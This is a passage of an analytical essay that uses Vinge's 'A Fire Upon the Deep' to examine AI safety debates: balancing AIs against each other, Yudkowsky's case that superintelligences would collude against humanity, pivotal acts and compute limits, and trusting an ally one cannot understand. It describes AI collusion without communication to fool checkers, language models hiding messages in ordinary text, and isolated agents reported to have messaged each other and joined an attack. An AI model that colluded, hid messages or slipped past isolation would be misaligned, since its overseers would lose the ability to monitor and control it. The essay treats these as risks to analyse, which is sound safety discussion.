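3. It sees the danger in time.
4. It doesn't side with the hostile one.
5. People survive the fight.

A "friendly" Power need not care about anybody. It could protect the Beyond if it had its own reasons to destroy the Blight and didn't do too much damage along the way.

The argument succeeds only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 33 percent chance of succeeding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 90 percent each, the chance would be 59 percent. These figures are invented, and anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into enough steps. Still, the argument can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each premise is fairly plausible.

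One version of the idea easily meets several of the premises. In *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a participant suggested that if somebody worked out how to make AI friendly, a friendly superintelligence would ensure that no unfriendly one arose later. It would have no equal to fight or side with. Another participant thought this relied on too many what-ifs. The biggest is probably that the friendly superintelligence comes first. It doesn't in the novel, where the Blight first ruled billions of years before anyone had heard of Old One.

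### How the premises fare in the novel

Old One is friendly in the weak sense that it means people no harm and ends up with the same enemy as Ravna. It never sides with the Blight, but it sees the danger too late and is too weak to stop the Blight.

Old One acted late, but by its own account it might have died even if it had acted sooner. Vinge never shows the Powers combining against the Blight. A group of them might have beaten it when it was new, but they seem to have left it alone until it attacked them one at a time.

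Old One's lateness is more surprising. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, which deliberately states its points without hedges, claims that detection is more important than prevention. Old One is a difficult case for anyone who relies on detection, because it had a far better mind than anyone in the Beyond and plenty of information about the Blight, and it still drew the wrong conclusion.

Old One's loyalty is less reliable than it seems, because the Blight can take over minds. An ally of the Beyond could therefore change sides without deciding to, as the Skroderiders can and as Sandor apparently does.

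People do badly even a long way from the fight, since the attack that destroys Relay is only a diversion.

The Countermeasure is a different kind of protector, and it passes and fails in different places.

| Premise | Old One | The Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly superintelligence exists | Yes, in the weak sense | The device has no mind, but its makers opposed the Blight |
| It is strong enough | No | Probably, though Ravna never learns whether the surge reached the Blight itself |
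| It sees the danger in time | No | It sees nothing; Pham sets it off with about five minutes to spare |
| It doesn't side with the enemy | It stays loyal | It has no mind for the Blight to persuade |
| People survive | Relay falls | Most of the galaxy survives, but an enormous number of people don't |

The last row is a serious problem for the argument, because "people survive" is true of the galaxy as a whole but doesn't help anyone on the submerged worlds.

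### The case for balancing AIs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, told *Time* in early 2024 that if an AI behaves badly, smarter and better AIs will take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He thinks good AIs will exist because engineers will choose what their systems are for. In August 2025 he wrote that designers should build in fixed objectives, including empathy and submission to humans, as the machine equivalent of instincts. He also expects progress to be gradual and spread across many developers, so no bad system should get far ahead.

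Police usually win because they have far more people and money than any one criminal. The Powers might have had the same advantage over the Blight if they had acted together. For LeCun's comparison with police to hold, the good AIs must combine early. But an alliance of AIs that can defeat any rival could also defeat people, so he relies heavily on the AIs' built-in instincts.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts less weight on having a powerful protector. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he calls d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics and software that engineers can mathematically prove secure. Where defence is easy, a hostile AI gains less from being a little cleverer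 than everyone else, and people may not need a protector that can defeat it.

Events in Vinge's novel count against this idea. The Blight gets into the frigate through a single sensor and cripples Relay with a few grams of matter. If attack were always this easy, defence would be hopeless. But Relay's reliance on agrav makes the damage much worse, and Buterin's proposal is a reason to build a plainer, sturdier station beforehand.

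In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann write that political philosophy advanced when people moved from asking who should rule to asking whether there had to be a single ruler at all. They call an AI that takes over the world and treats people well "a 'Benevolent Dictator' scenario at best". Their alternative is civilization, which they consider a superintelligence already. It contains governments, companies, people and machines with different aims, and it has no overall goal. It works mostly through voluntary exchanges from which both sides expect to gain. They would like developers to release any breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across the board) to many parties at once, so that no single system could dominate.

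They accept that a sudden breakthrough by one system is both more likely and more dangerous than a slow one. They answer that anyone who could give that system the right goal could also stop it from seizing power, and should use that ability to spread the technology.

Their plan has two demanding requirements. The first is secure software, because AIs loose in the world will keep to the rules only where other systems can enforce them, and most of today's software is too insecure for that. Peterson and colleagues think that programmers have known most of the remedies since the 1960s and 1970s, but that a multi-trillion-dollar industry now rests on the insecure foundations and won't easily be rebuilt. The second is some way for people to live once their work has little economic value. The paper suggests a one-time, gradual distribution of tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so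 that everyone would own some capital. This gives the premise about survival more substance, since people who lived through a contest between AIs but owned nothing afterwards would depend on the winners' kindness.

The Beyond has many of the features that Peterson and colleagues want. Hundreds of millions of worlds trade with each other under no common ruler, most of them have machines as clever as people, and the system has lasted a very long time. But the Blight got in through its networks, which is a good argument for Peterson and colleagues' insistence on secure computing.

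Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asks the narrower question of whether people could safely get useful answers from superhuman systems they don't trust by having the systems check each other. In 2022 he revised a section of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* to answer the objection that such systems would inevitably collude. He argues that collusion depends on conditions designers can control. A few similar systems can collude easily if they communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. Collusion is hard among many systems with different training and opposed jobs, especially if their communication is limited and one defector can expose the plot. So he would have some systems propose answers and others look for faults. He would also treat each problem as a separate, one-off decision, and could even deny the systems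 a shared clock, which would make a coordinated move difficult to time.

Drexler claims only that some arrangement avoids collusion, so to refute him a critic would have to show that almost every arrangement fails. This is logically correct but less helpful to someone choosing a plan. One reader replied that people need to know how likely an approach is to work, and that identical copies of one system seemed reasonably likely to collude. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source. Another reader doubted that large numbers help, since dictators keep their inner circles small because large ones are harder to police. Drexler answered that defectors make big conspiracies difficult even among people, and that designers can make AIs differ more from each other than people do.

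Drexler has since developed the idea and now recommends "open agencies", in which people guide many AI systems with separate roles, in place of a single opaque agent. In January 2025, he wrote in his newsletter *AI Prospects* that we don't have to trust entities smarter than us.

### The case that AIs would leave people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, thinks these plans fail because the superintelligences would side with each other. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone on anything like the present course. In one entry, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He argues that they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with us, because they can work out how the others think and make agreements on that basis. People can't read a superintelligence's mind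 well enough to join in.

He gives an example of how the AIs could collude without communicating. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker is clever enough to verify the commitment, it can accept without any message passing between them, and the people who set them against each other will see nothing wrong.

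Yudkowsky made the same case in reply to Drexler. If twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, he wrote, there is "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect". He allowed that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would stop somebody else from building a stronger one six months later. Drexler answered that weak systems could still do excellent engineering and planning, and that defenders could use them to prepare first, with far greater physical resources than any later attacker would have.

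The political scientist James Fearon set out the simple math behind the argument about cooperation in 1995, for wars between states. Suppose two AIs could fight over everything there is, each with an even chance of winning, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent of the prize, on average. Any peaceful split that gives both of them more than 40 percent is better for both than fighting. More generally, if one side wins with probability *w* and the fight destroys a share *c*, the first side will accept anything above *w*(1 − *c*) and the second anything above (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*). These add up to 1 − *c*, which is less than the whole, so if fighting destroys anything, there is a deal that both prefer.

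Human support can be worth something to the AIs in this calculation. If it raised one AI's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, it would be worth 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent of everything, to that AI. In principle the two could bid against each other for our help, which is roughly what people who favour a balance hope for. But if the AIs settle first, there is no fight for us to influence, and our support is worth nothing to them.

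Fearon gave reasons why wars happen anyway. Rivals may misjudge each other's strength or have an incentive to bluff about it, and they may be unable to trust a bargain that the stronger side could break later. One of Yudkowsky's critics used this last point to argue that two AIs which want to rebuild the universe in different ways are natural enemies, and that any alliance between them will end when one can overpower the other. Another participant replied that the alliance needs to last only long enough to get rid of people, because both AIs would rather do that and then toss a coin for the universe than risk people switching them both off.

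The main factual disagreement is whether AIs could trust each other enough to coordinate. A reader replying to Yudkowsky supposed that AIs would read each other's source code, copy their minds and learn directly from each other's experiences, which would make coordination easy. Another reader answered that current machine learning doesn't normally produce systems that can share their states of mind, and that connecting them would take effort. Rival companies would also have good reason to keep their systems closed to each other. This seems right about early systems, but it is much less reassuring about later ones, which might find their own ways to prove to each other that they can be trusted.

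Yudkowsky and Peterson et al. each argue that the knowledge required by the other's plan for control would make that plan unnecessary. Peterson et al. say that if you can shape one AI's goals, you don't need to rely on a single AI. Yudkowsky says that if you understood AIs well enough to join their agreements, you wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several, because you could negotiate with one or build one that you knew would cooperate. Both could be right, in which case neither plan helps people who lack that knowledge.

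Old One's loyalty is poor evidence against Yudkowsky. The Blight kills other Powers, so Old One could not believe any offer it made. A more reasonable Perversion might have proposed a treaty dividing the Beyond. The other Powers would have had reason to listen, since they normally gain a lot from cooperating, and nothing suggests that people get a say in their agreements. Ordinary relations between Powers may already be close to what Yudkowsky describes, and the Beyond may be safe from them mostly because they take little interest in it.

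### Evidence of collusion so far

Nobody can test superintelligences yet, so the evidence comes from much simpler systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. They may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, they may fight, or they may collude, which means cooperating when people need them to compete.

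In one of the report's cases, pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations, and profit margins then rose at those that had adopted it and had competitors nearby. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, which they could have done without anyone telling them to fix prices. The case fits Drexler's list of danger signs because it involves a couple of similar programs that interact every day and have access to each other's prices, so it is weak evidence that collusion would survive in the conditions he recommends. The report also covers experiments in which language models hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. These are more worrying for Drexler because his plan relies on limiting communication between the systems.

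The report's distinction between fighting and collusion also shows how little room for error a balancing plan has. AIs that are too friendly to each other may combine against people, while AIs that are too hostile may fight, which casts doubt on the premise that people survive. Somebody has to keep them competing without going to war for as long as the arrangement is supposed to last. Human institutions manage this with companies, and less reliably with countries.

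In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described a failure outside the laboratory exercises. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and many of them had joined in an attack. This is direct evidence that isolation can fail even when the people in charge believe it is in place. If present-day agents can get around such barriers, smarter ones presumably could too.

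It is far from a test of superintelligence, though. The agents were not rivals, and nobody had told them to catch each other, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether systems with opposed goals would cooperate. METR could describe what these agents had exchanged, whereas the far more capable systems Yudkowsky has in mind could make agreements without sending any messages for investigators to find.

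### Removing the conditions for superintelligence

The Blight loses to a change that would have left Old One just as helpless, whereas the five premises assume that two minds will fight and one will win.

The nearest real equivalent to a Zone is computing power. Developers train and run the most capable AI on very large numbers of specialized chips, and nobody could operate a superintelligence, friendly or hostile, without enough of them. Cutting off the supply of chips would be closer to what Pham does than a contest between a good AI and a bad one. No published source seems to have compared the Countermeasure with proposals to cut off computing power, so the comparison is an interpretation.

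*LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to this topic. It compares the humans who woke the Blight with people who think they can keep a dangerous AI isolated and switch it off. It says that superintelligences in the Transcend who care about people in the Beyond help to stop the Blight, and that we have little reason to expect the same luck. The warning is fair, but the post doesn't mention the Countermeasure, and the novel never establishes that these superintelligences care about people. A weapon that somebody left behind saves the galaxy, and we can't count on having one either.

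Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act" is a closer match than anything in the debate about balance. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that it isn't enough for one careful group to build a safe AI, because within about two years of the leader gaining the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too. The careful group must therefore use its AI for one large act that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that do most of the computing for AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. Elsewhere he says that melting the chips would count only if it also prevented anyone from building new systems with more than one networked chip. That would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to allow it again.

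Like Yudkowsky's nanomachines, the Countermeasure works on what minds run on, affects friend and enemy alike, and needs only one person to set it off. The two differ in what it takes to use them, because the nanomachines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world. The AI directing them would therefore have to be extremely capable, which would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain it. He is sure that there is no "pivotal weak act", something an AI too weak to be dangerous could do that would still stop all other AIs.

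Using Vinge's Countermeasure is very nearly a pivotal weak act. The device can't think, so it can't turn on its users, yet it stops the Blight across thousands of light-years. This is possible in the novel because the galaxy's physics already severely limits intelligence, so the device only has to move that limit, and because someone far cleverer than the characters designed it. Yudkowsky thinks that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the book would contain the simple methods that actually work. The Straumers' archive is like that textbook, except that it is five billion years old and contains the Blight as well as the Countermeasure.

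Even so, the device doesn't completely avoid Yudkowsky's problem. The reverse surge helps the Blight's fleet for a few minutes before stopping it. A group that built a powerful AGI to burn the world's GPUs would run the same kind of risk, because it would have to create something very dangerous before it could make the world safer.

Unlike the Slow Zone, a limit on computing power could leave most other technology unaffected. The same LessWrong post compares what the computers on Ravna's ship can do once it is stuck in the Slow Zone to what ours could do in 2022. Limiting AI chips enough to return the world to that level would be expensive and unpopular, but hospitals, farms and power stations worked in 2022.

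But limits on chips would need policing, which the Slow Zone doesn't. Yudkowsky has himself moved toward such limits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, proposes that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, adds measures they worked out with their technical governance team and outside advisers. They call these first drafts and say that they aren't experts in international law. The Slow Zone also holds back both hardware and software, whereas limits on chips would weaken over time unless progress in software stopped too, since better methods get more out of the same hardware.

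Buterin prefers defence to prohibition, but he has also considered turning off computing power. In January 2025 he described a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if milder measures, such as legal liability, proved inadequate. He suggested that large AI machines could contain a chip that lets them run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week, and that it could be made practically impossible to approve one machine without approving them all. This makes his proposal the most like Vinge's Zones, because nobody could exempt a favoured company or country.

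The Tines' world shows what living under such limits might be like. Most of the refugee children in *The Children of the Sky* grew up with nearly superhuman machines. They have no patience with a computer that can't do their thinking for them, and their frustration grows into a political rebellion. The 2026 post sympathizes with them, and its author would want those tools back too, "even if getting them back would put the entire galaxy at risk". If people feel this way about a limit that no vote can change, they would push much harder against one their own governments had imposed.

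A plan for a sudden shutdown would also make rivals nervous. Peterson and colleagues describe this problem for automatic defences against nanotechnology, and see no simple answer to it. Everyone would gain if all countries switched on a shared defence at the same time, but the first to be ready might attack instead, and fear of this gives everyone a reason to strike early. A group known to be preparing to burn other people's GPUs would face the same problem, and its own government might well arrest its members.

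*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that humanity needs to make a large change of course, but that it is a mistake to expect one person, institution or AI to make it in a single act. Its example is an "AI immune system" that many parties could build together. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This is a small-scale version of the Countermeasure, because it disables the machinery without trying to reason with the AI running on it. A false alarm would ruin a building's electronics, which is far less harm than Pham's surge does when it destroys whole civilizations. Someone would still have to decide what counts as rogue, and a clever enough AI would try to avoid detection.

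Ravna needed superhuman help to win, so the novel's victory isn't purely a shutdown. People on Earth are better placed in that respect. They already make the chips, in factories that other people can find, and could limit them without superhuman help. But the Countermeasure works on a superintelligence that is already active and hunting for it, while chip inspections would have to take place before a superintelligence became active.

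## Trusting an ally one cannot understand

Ravna and her companions trust the godshatter with their lives throughout the eight-month voyage, although none of them knows what it intends. Vinge seems to have thought this was central to the book. In a note at chapter 33, where he was collecting title ideas, he wrote that "betrayal in some form is the essence of most of what is going on" and added that the same was true of trust and naïveté.

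### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her article *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. They relied on him, but if he had overslept one day, he wouldn't have betrayed them or even let them down. For Baier, people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill. They make themselves vulnerable to ill will or indifference, but don't expect either.

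In chapter 37, Woodcarver relies on Vendacious without trusting him. She uses what he tells her about Steel's hidden troops, although he has already betrayed her once. She doesn't have to suppose that he wishes her well, because he knows that he will live only if she keeps her promise to spare him. His information is accurate, and her soldiers surprise the troops who were waiting to ambush them.

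The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, by Carolyn McLeod, adds that we usually expect the people we trust to be competent as well as willing. It also says that monitoring people reduces the risk of depending on them, but past some point it means we no longer trust them much. For example, a parent who phones the babysitter every ten minutes has little trust in the babysitter.

Someone who can't judge a helper's character can still try to understand the helper's reasons or check the results. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check, without knowing how the stranger found them or whether he is honest. Ravna can't use either method on the Countermeasure. She doesn't understand how it works, and she can't check the result until Pham has done something that nobody can undo.

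By Baier's standard, Ravna trusts Pham and only relies on the godshatter. Her attitude to Old One is less clear. She was furious when it refused to help Jefri, which suggests trust, since people don't usually get furious with things they merely rely on. But she had little evidence that it cared about her, so she could justify only reliance.

Baier also suggested a moral test for trusting relationships, which is roughly whether they would survive if each side knew what the other was counting on. Old One's hold on Pham fails this test because it depended on his believing a lie about his own past.

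### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for our position when we think about an agent so intelligent that we cannot predict exactly what it will do. The term is named after Vinge, who once tried to write a story about such a mind. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

Yudkowsky's usual example is chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it does by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't always predict its moves, but she can be very confident that it will beat her, because she knows that it is trying to win and plays better than she does.

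In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why this confidence is meaningful. He imagines a substitute for Kasparov who picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's next move. If Yudkowsky thinks there is a 30 percent chance Kasparov will move his bishop, the substitute moves it 30 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet he expects Kasparov to win and the substitute to lose. Believing that Kasparov is good at chess therefore adds a prediction about how the game will end.

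This prediction requires knowing what the player wants and that he is strong enough to get it. Ravna knows neither of these things about Old One. It died while telling her what to fetch, and it was losing to the Blight at the time.

Even if Ravna knew that the godshatter's goal was to destroy the Blight, she could predict little about the future it would aim for except that the Blight would be gone. A chess player will sacrifice every piece except the king if that wins the game, so knowing that the player wants to win is not enough to predict whether a particular pawn will survive. The surge fits the godshatter's goal, but Ravna doesn't see it coming.

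She also has trouble working out the godshatter's goal from its moves, just as a beginner watching a grandmaster give away his queen can't tell whether he has seen a forced win, made a mistake or taken a bribe.

### The ramscoop order

In chapter 33, Ravna asks the surviving warships of Sjandra Kei for help. She reaches Group Captain Kjet Svensndot using part of a cipher that the two Skroderiders had been carrying as cargo. Kjet's company made the cipher, so the conversation is private. But Blueshell points out that the cipher can't prove who is calling, and Kjet has standing orders to ignore any message that uses it.

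Kjet relays the call to his headquarters, where the fleet's owner, Limmende, turns Pham down. If Pham is telling the truth, she says, something useful and dangerous lies ahead, and he and the Blight are both unusually well placed to use it. If she loses her ships fighting the Blight's fleet, Pham will have the prize to himself, and she fears what he may turn out to be. Her chief of staff says they are willing to die, "but not to be pawns in a game of monsters". They will follow Pham in battle only if he turns back and lets them board his ship.

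This is the best argument anyone in the novel makes against trusting Pham, and it probably comes from the Blight. Headquarters sent no current images, so Kjet's ship filled the gap with old advertising footage showing officers who had transferred to other posts before Sjandra Kei fell. The flagship has also taken in some Skroderiders as emergency hires. Ravna concludes that the people Kjet thinks are running the fleet no longer command it. Limmende's argument is still good. An honest commander might well have made it, and might also have asked to inspect the ship, but agreeing to an inspection here would have handed the *Out of Band II* to the enemy.

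Kjet asks what Pham can do with the thing at the Bottom. Ravna says she doesn't know, and neither does Pham. She believes in him because she "was there for some of it", but she can't think how to make Kjet believe. Kjet listens partly because she reminds him of Ølvira, the woman he named his ship after, who died at Sjandra Kei, and partly because he thinks anything able to destroy the Blight would be "unwholesomely weird", so the strangeness of Ravna's story makes it more credible to him. That second reason is a poor one, because a trap could be just as strange. But he also offers to ask friends in the fleet whether headquarters has fallen, the part of her story he can check.

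The Slow Zone then engulfs all three ships. While they wait for it to recede, Pham plays back recordings of the pursuing fleets. He says that when they get out he will know what to do, "Not why I must do it, but what."

Pham gives Kjet's side targets in the Blight's fleet, which turn out to be the ships with ramscoops. The choice seems pointless because ramscoops are useless in a faster-than-light chase. Kjet's people sacrifice their ships, but much of the Blight's fleet survives and keeps coming. By chapter 37 something in Pham has broken, and he is bewildered by what the godshatter has led him to do. One of Vinge's draft readers found it discouraging not to know why the battle was a success and suggested making more of this at the end.

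Ravna fears that Pham's advice is nonsense and understands it only when the surge is about to strand the surviving ships, none of which has a ramscoop.

The order depended on a chain of trust. Kjet had to trust Ravna, who trusted Pham, who trusted the godshatter, whose plan also had to be right. If, for illustration, each of these four links had a 90 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 66 percent chance that all four held (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Kjet was at the far end of the chain, and his people were the ones who died.

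### The reverse surge

The reverse surge gives Ravna much better grounds for suspicion. It speeds up the enemy fleet, and when she asks Pham why he is helping the Blight, his face goes blank.

The voyage is ending roughly as Ravna would have expected if the godshatter had been working for the Blight all along. On the evidence alone, she has less reason to trust Pham now than at any other point in the book, though he is minutes from winning.

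Pham's explanation gives Ravna some reason for trust before there is any proof, because it accounts for several things that had puzzled her for weeks. In his account, the device's uncoordinated efforts caused the Zone storms, the retreating boundary is the start of a much bigger wave, and the ramscoop order makes sense because that wave will strand the fleet. An impostor could have made up the explanation on the spot, but not the battle, which took place before she reached the planet.

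Ravna probably couldn't have stopped Pham anyway. When she reaches for him near the end, the Countermeasure cuts her arms. By then she has already decided whether to trust anyone.

### The skrodes

According to Skroderider tradition, an unknown benefactor long ago gave the race its skrodes, without which Riders can hardly move or remember. But whoever controls a skrode has a great deal of control over its Rider, and the Blight can control skrodes.

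The crew discovers the danger at Harmonious Repose, where they have stopped to repair the ship. As SuperSummary recounts, Pham notices twenty warships nearby and wonders whether the local traders are as frightened as they seem. When the Riders leave the ship to complete a sale, he counts the locks along their route and has the ship watch for approaching vessels. But the danger is in the skrodes, the carts that carry his two friends. The Blight takes over Greenstalk, and Pham has to destroy her skrode. During the chase that follows, the Blight's fleet sends the ship thirty messages in the skrodes' maintenance format. Pham has the ship reject them unread, then worries that the command might not have worked, since Riders designed the ship.

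In chapter 33 Ravna calls the skrodes "traps waiting to be sprung". Pham thinks the Blight must also have helped design the Riders themselves, because Greenstalk was taken over so smoothly. Greenstalk says that Blueshell secretly fears this too and is desperate to convince Pham that it isn't true, so that he can believe it himself.

In December 1990 Vinge noted an idea for a new type of villain, a "falsefriend" who plants trapdoors in software that he gives away, especially to close friends. The skrodes' maker is a falsefriend on a huge scale.

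The skrodes are a serious problem for anyone who judges a gift by its results. They had worked well for an immense time. Every Rider could have sincerely testified to that, but the Riders didn't know about the trap. Testing would have revealed it only if somebody happened to send a skrode the right signal.

Pham uses Blueshell's help without trusting him, making him explain every step and touch nothing. This is a reasonable way to rely on someone dangerous, but Blueshell is loyal throughout, and the precaution helps cause the fire aboard the ship. "I had to balance the risks, and I messed up," Pham tells Ravna afterwards, adding that there may be no balance.

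### Telling a gift from a trap

The godshatter looks uncomfortably like a skrode. A far more intelligent being made each of them and put it where it could control someone's behaviour, without explaining its full purpose. Greenstalk had no idea that her skrode was a trap, so Pham's conviction that he still has charge of his soul is weak evidence that he does.

Ravna's main evidence that the godshatter is different is that it shares her enemy, its help has worked so far, Old One died, and she has no alternative.

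The shared enemy is the weakest of the first three at the start, because she has only Old One's word for it, and a servant of the Blight would also have claimed to be fighting the Blight. Old One's death is better evidence, since a living impostor would have had reason to keep talking to her. But she sees only Pham's collapse, not the death itself, and never hears from Old One again. Even if she is certain of the death, it shows only that Old One was the Blight's enemy, not that it cared what happened to her.

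Old One's record is mixed. It was right about the attack, the agrav and the ship, but someone setting a trap would also begin by being right, particularly if they needed Ravna alive. The later record is worse, with the fire and a battle that seems to have failed. When Ravna finds Pham in the refugee ship, she thinks of godshatter as having twice been "the companion to disaster". Steel's good conduct has also badly fooled her. For months she sends him designs for weapons and equipment, believing that he is protecting Jefri. His reports about his defences are often true, and he treats the boy kindly because he needs him, but in chapter 37 he looks forward to killing Jefri.

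Pham comes close to identifying better evidence that the godshatter was not working for the Blight. He argues that Blueshell and Greenstalk must have been innocent when they came to Relay, because otherwise the Blight would have known about the Tines' world from the beginning, and it knew nothing until Harmonious Repose. The same reasoning applies to the godshatter, though this is an interpretation. For months after Relay fell, the Blight searched for the Countermeasure far from the Bottom, while the godshatter was already on its way there. If the godshatter had been the Blight's agent, that search would have been a waste of effort.

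The table shows how much difference this could make. The percentages are invented, and for simplicity the pieces of evidence are independent.

| What Ravna knows | Chance if the gift is genuine | Chance if the Blight planted it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker says the Blight is killing it | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Its warnings at Relay come true | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Old One is never heard from again | 100% | 50% | 2 |
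| The Blight spends months looking in the wrong places | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Ravna has no better plan | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Suppose Ravna starts with a one in five chance that the gift is genuine, or odds of one to four. She multiplies the odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence. The first three rows raise the chance to about 40 percent, and the Blight's long search raises it to about 92 percent. If she then gives the reverse surge a 5 percent chance if the gift is genuine and an 80 percent chance if it is a trap, her estimate falls to about 43 percent. That is still more than twice her starting estimate, but it would be strange for her to feel much confidence.

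The best evidence is therefore something a deceiver would have found burdensome or pointless to fake. Such evidence is hard to find for the skrodes, because their trap was dormant and the Blight had not yet revived. A cautious Rider could only have noticed that his whole race depended on a device from an unknown giver, and wondered what the giver got in return.

The evidence also doesn't rule out that the godshatter was the Blight's sincere enemy but had its own plans for the Beyond that were nearly as bad. Limmende made this point about monsters, and nothing Ravna learns before the surge really answers it. Even success may not settle the question. More than a hundred thousand years after one of the Dirokimes came home with godshatter, they still disagree about whether he was a gift or a curse.

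### Having no alternative

By the time she lands, Ravna has no other way of beating the Blight. This is an excellent reason to let Pham try, but it gives her no more reason to trust the godshatter.

Baier argues that most of us can't trust someone at will just because they say "Trust me!" Either we already trust the speaker, or we need some reason to start. We can choose to act as though we trusted someone, which is closer to what Ravna does with the godshatter.

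Whether Ravna should take the gamble depends on what happens if it goes wrong. Suppose she has a 1 percent chance of winning without the godshatter, and a 50 percent chance with it if it is genuine. If losing is equally bad whether or not she walks into a trap, she should use it as long as the chance that it is genuine is above 2 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.5), even if she thinks it is probably a trap.

Now suppose that an ordinary defeat would leave half the galaxy free, while a trap would hand the Blight everything. On average, refusing the godshatter saves 50.5 percent of the galaxy (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5), using a genuine one saves 75 percent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), and using a false one saves nothing. Ravna should then use it only if the chance that it is genuine is above 67 percent (0.505 ÷ 0.75). The claim "We have nothing to lose" therefore needs checking. Sandor had suggested that the Blight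 might be looking for something that would make it stronger, so a trap worse than defeat was a real possibility.

Ravna is also deciding for others. She may have nothing left to lose, but many civilizations in the Low Beyond still do have something to lose, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

A helper's offer is also suspicious when it is the only one left. Ravna had warned Pham that a Perversion invents emergencies, and Old One gave her only minutes to board the ship. She could see for herself that the emergency was real, because Relay was falling. When people can't check this, a lack of alternatives should make them more careful about the helper, even if they accept the help.

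### The children's dispute

Vinge returned to these questions in *The Children of the Sky*. *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), a Publishers Weekly interview with him, describes the book as showing that even advanced people in the far future struggle with social and technical difficulties. Ravna has gradually woken the children from the High Lab and is trying to prepare them for the arrival of the Blight's fleet. Ten years after the surge, she learns that some of them, who call themselves the Disaster Study Group, don't believe her. They think the fleet is coming to rescue them and that the real evil was the Countermeasure, which destroyed countless civilizations.

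The children's case is stronger than it looks to a reader who has seen inside the Blight's mind in the prologue, because the children don't have that knowledge. The argument below is a reconstruction of the best one they could make from what they know, not a summary of their speeches.

The Children went to sleep in a civilization with nearly superhuman machines, where their parents were brilliant researchers, and woke up among doglike aliens with medieval technology. Ravna, who tells them that their parents released a monster, was never at the High Lab. Much of what she knows about the Blight reached her through several translations over the Known Net, which people in the Beyond call the Net of a Million Lies. The only catastrophe the Children can confirm is the surge, because they are living in it, and Ravna's side caused it.

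Ravna's account also makes Pham the obvious suspect for anyone looking for a man controlled by a malign superintelligence. She says a Power rebuilt him to be its agent and later, as it died, filled his head with programs. Even he couldn't tell whether his memories were real. He went into trances, gave orders he couldn't explain and finally merged with an alien machine that may have killed more people than the Blight. The surge cut the planet off from everybody who could have confirmed or denied Ravna's story, and she can't show that it reached the Blight.

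Ravna also has an interest in being believed. She uses the danger from the fleet to justify spending the colony's effort on advanced technology, on her schedule, while the children want better medicine. When they make her hand over control of the ship, she secretly keeps a higher level of access, which turns out to be fortunate but is also what a suspicious child would have accused her of doing.

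The best reply is that the children's own parents packed them into coldsleep boxes and secretly sent them away with the Countermeasure on board, which is hard to explain if the thing at the High Lab was friendly. A skeptic could say that something else had fooled the parents, perhaps the Countermeasure itself. This is possible, since two things did wake up in the archive. But the skeptic would also have to believe that all the adults who fled were wrong about what they were fleeing, and that the fleet meant well when it chased an unarmed rescue ship across the Beyond.

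Greenstalk could have told them what it was like to be controlled by the Blight. Her testimony would have been the closest thing to direct evidence on the planet, but it probably would not have persuaded everyone, because she had suffered something like brain damage and depended on Ravna during her recovery.

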